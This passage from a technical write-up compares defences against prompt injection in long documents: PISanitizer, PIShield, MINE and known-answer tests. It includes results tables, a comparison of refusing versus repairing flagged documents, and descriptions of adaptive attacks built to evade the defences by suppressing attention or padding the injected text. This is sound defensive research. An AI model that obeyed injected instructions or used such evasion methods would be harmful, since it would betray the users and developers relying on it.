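A known-answer test works only if the model still follows the detection instruction after thousands of tokens of clean text. PISanitizer's instruction doesn't compete with the document in this way, because it tells the model to follow any instructions the document contains. In a clean document with no instructions, no run of tokens should receive unusually high attention.

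PISanitizer's performance depends heavily on the instruction it uses. When Geng and colleagues used the target instruction instead of one to obey the text, the model attended to the passages it needed for the answer, and PISanitizer deleted some of them. The score on clean contexts from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, fell from 0.59 to 0.42. With no instruction, 10% of the simplest attacks succeeded, compared with 4% or less with each of four instructions to obey the text. Judging tokens in runs also worked better than judging each one separately. With separate judgments, a low threshold deleted useful text and a high one let up to 16% of combined attacks through.

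The table shows the results for the combined attack with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the sanitizing model and the backend LLM. PISanitizer left all the scores on clean contexts unchanged. Cells with an arrow give the figure without a defence, then with PISanitizer.

| Task | Score on clean contexts | Score under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 0.32 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 92% → 0% |
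| Questions about several documents | 0.59 | 0.24 → 0.59 | 66% → 1% |
| Summary of a government report | 0.34 | 0.03 → 0.34 | 97% → 0% |
| Summary of several news articles | 0.28 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 91% → 0% |
| Completing code | 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.37 | 73% → 0% |
| Finding the right paragraph | 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.98 | 27% → 1% |

PISanitizer kept the ASR to at most 4% across all six attacks in the main experiment, including an optimised one that succeeded in up to 100% of cases without a defence. Performance on code completion didn't fully recover, probably because losing a few clean tokens harms it more than it harms summarisation. About a fifth of the tokens that PISanitizer removed from contaminated contexts were clean.

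Cleaning a context of thousands of tokens took about 1.8 seconds on a high-end graphics card. The small Llama model can also protect a larger commercial one. The combined attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 68% of the code-completion tests, and in none of them after PISanitizer cleaned the context.

Geng and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a dilemma, because the more strongly an injected instruction compels a model, the more attention it attracts. They tested this with six adaptive attacks. One told the model to do nothing if it had received PISanitizer's instruction, and another put ten copies of the letter X between the injected tokens to break up the peaks in attention. Two used an algorithm to reduce the attention on the injected text. None of the six succeeded in more than 4% of cases.

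These tests covered only one dataset, and the optimised attacks were fairly weak. Without a defence, each worked in 62% of cases, compared with 96% for the ordinary optimised attack. Geng and colleagues say that the algorithm had difficulty making the backend LLM follow the injected prompt while also reducing attention. A better algorithm might do both. The dilemma is also less strict when the sanitizing model and the backend LLM differ, because a prompt could then work on one and not the other.

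There is also little evidence on how PISanitizer handles clean documents that contain harmless instructions. It removed almost nothing from the clean contexts, but these were research papers, news and reports, which seldom tell their readers what to do. If an email asks for a confirmation, PISanitizer might remove the request, and a summary would then omit the most important line. A developer should test the method on such documents before relying on it. PISanitizer's performance against the authority message is also unknown, because LongPIBench doesn't include the method.

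### PIShield and MINE

PIShield needs neither a secret key nor an answer. The defender runs an open model over the document once and classifies it by the activations at the last token, which combine information from all the earlier tokens. If *h* is the list of these activations, a linear classifier with weights *w* and offset *b* calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

and flags the document if the score is above 0.5. Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 clean and 10,000 contaminated texts, and chose the layer of the model that separated held-out examples best. Some of the clean texts were Wikipedia passages of up to 10,000 words, so the classifier's training, unlike DataSentinel's, included long documents.

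On two long question-answering datasets, PIShield wrongly flagged 2% and 0% of clean texts and missed 0% and 2% of attacks. DataSentinel flagged every clean text in both. But the attack repeated the same malicious instruction three times in each document. In LongPIBench, where the authority message appeared once, PIShield missed 13% to 85% of attacks, depending on the task. The repetition may explain part of the difference, and so may the message, which is mostly praise and claims about the paper.

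PIShield has an adjustable threshold. It raised no false alarms on the 400 synthetic documents in LongPIBench, so a developer could try a threshold below 0.5 to see whether it catches more attacks without raising the false positive rate too much. Each check takes one pass through the model, which Zou and colleagues report is one twenty-third of the computation that DataSentinel uses.

MINE works differently from all these methods. It is a filter, not a detector, and it doesn't examine the internal activations of a language model that is processing the document. It splits the document into short spans, represents the user's question and each span as embeddings, and keeps the spans that best match the question and one another. An injected prompt on another subject should then drop out along with the irrelevant text. For a set of spans whose average embedding has cosine similarity *q* with the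 question, Phan and colleagues measure relevance as

−½ ln(1 − *q*²),

and subtract a penalty if the spans are far apart in meaning. A similarity of 0.6 gives a relevance of 0.22, while 0.2 gives only 0.02.

With contexts of about 4,000 words, the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 3.3% for any combination of the three backend LLMs and five fixed attacks. An attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings raised the ASR to 23%. MINE requires no training, and it was the fastest defence in that comparison on long contexts.

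The method suits questions that a few sentences can answer, but works poorly for reviewing a paper or checking a code change, where the model needs nearly the whole document. If the user had asked for a review, the authority message would probably also score well on relevance, because it is about the paper and its rating.

### Refusing a document or repairing it

| Option | Cost for a long document | What the defender needs | What a false alarm leads to |
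|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer test on 40 segments | 40 queries, about a minute one at a time | Any model for KAD, or an open one to fine-tune for DataSentinel | The application refuses a clean document |
| PromptLocate | More than ten minutes in the LongBench tests | An open model to fine-tune, GPT-2 and the target instruction | The application loses clean text, sometimes most of it |
| PISanitizer | About 1.8 seconds | An open model whose attention the defender can read | The application loses a short run of clean text |
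| PIShield | One pass through the model | An open model's activations and labelled training texts | The application refuses a clean document |
| MINE | Embeddings and a short optimisation | An embedding model and a specific question | There is no alarm, but useful text may drop out of any document |

None of these options needs access to the backend LLM's parameters, so a developer can use any of them in front of a closed commercial model.

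Refusing every flagged document is the safest response to a real attack, but at an FPR of 33% per document, the application also refuses one clean document in three. Refusal also lets an attacker who can post a comment on a page make the assistant reject the whole page. *PromptLocate* calls this denial of service and compares it with the risk that a repaired document still contains enough of the injected prompt to mislead the model.

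Repairing a document keeps the application running, but users may not know that text is missing. This is a minor problem in a news summary but a serious one in a résumé, where the missing line could be a qualification. The developer should keep the deleted passages, tell the user about them, and have a person check them when the output affects a decision about someone.

Long deletions could also serve as a warning of an attack, because PISanitizer usually removes almost nothing from clean text. A developer would have to measure the error rates of a rule based on deletion length.

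Some documents already consist of separate contributions, such as product reviews, forum comments or the messages in an email thread. The application can remove a suspicious contribution whole, without cutting sentences apart, and can identify the account that posted it. The detector should still read the contributions together, as the test with the three divided reviews shows.
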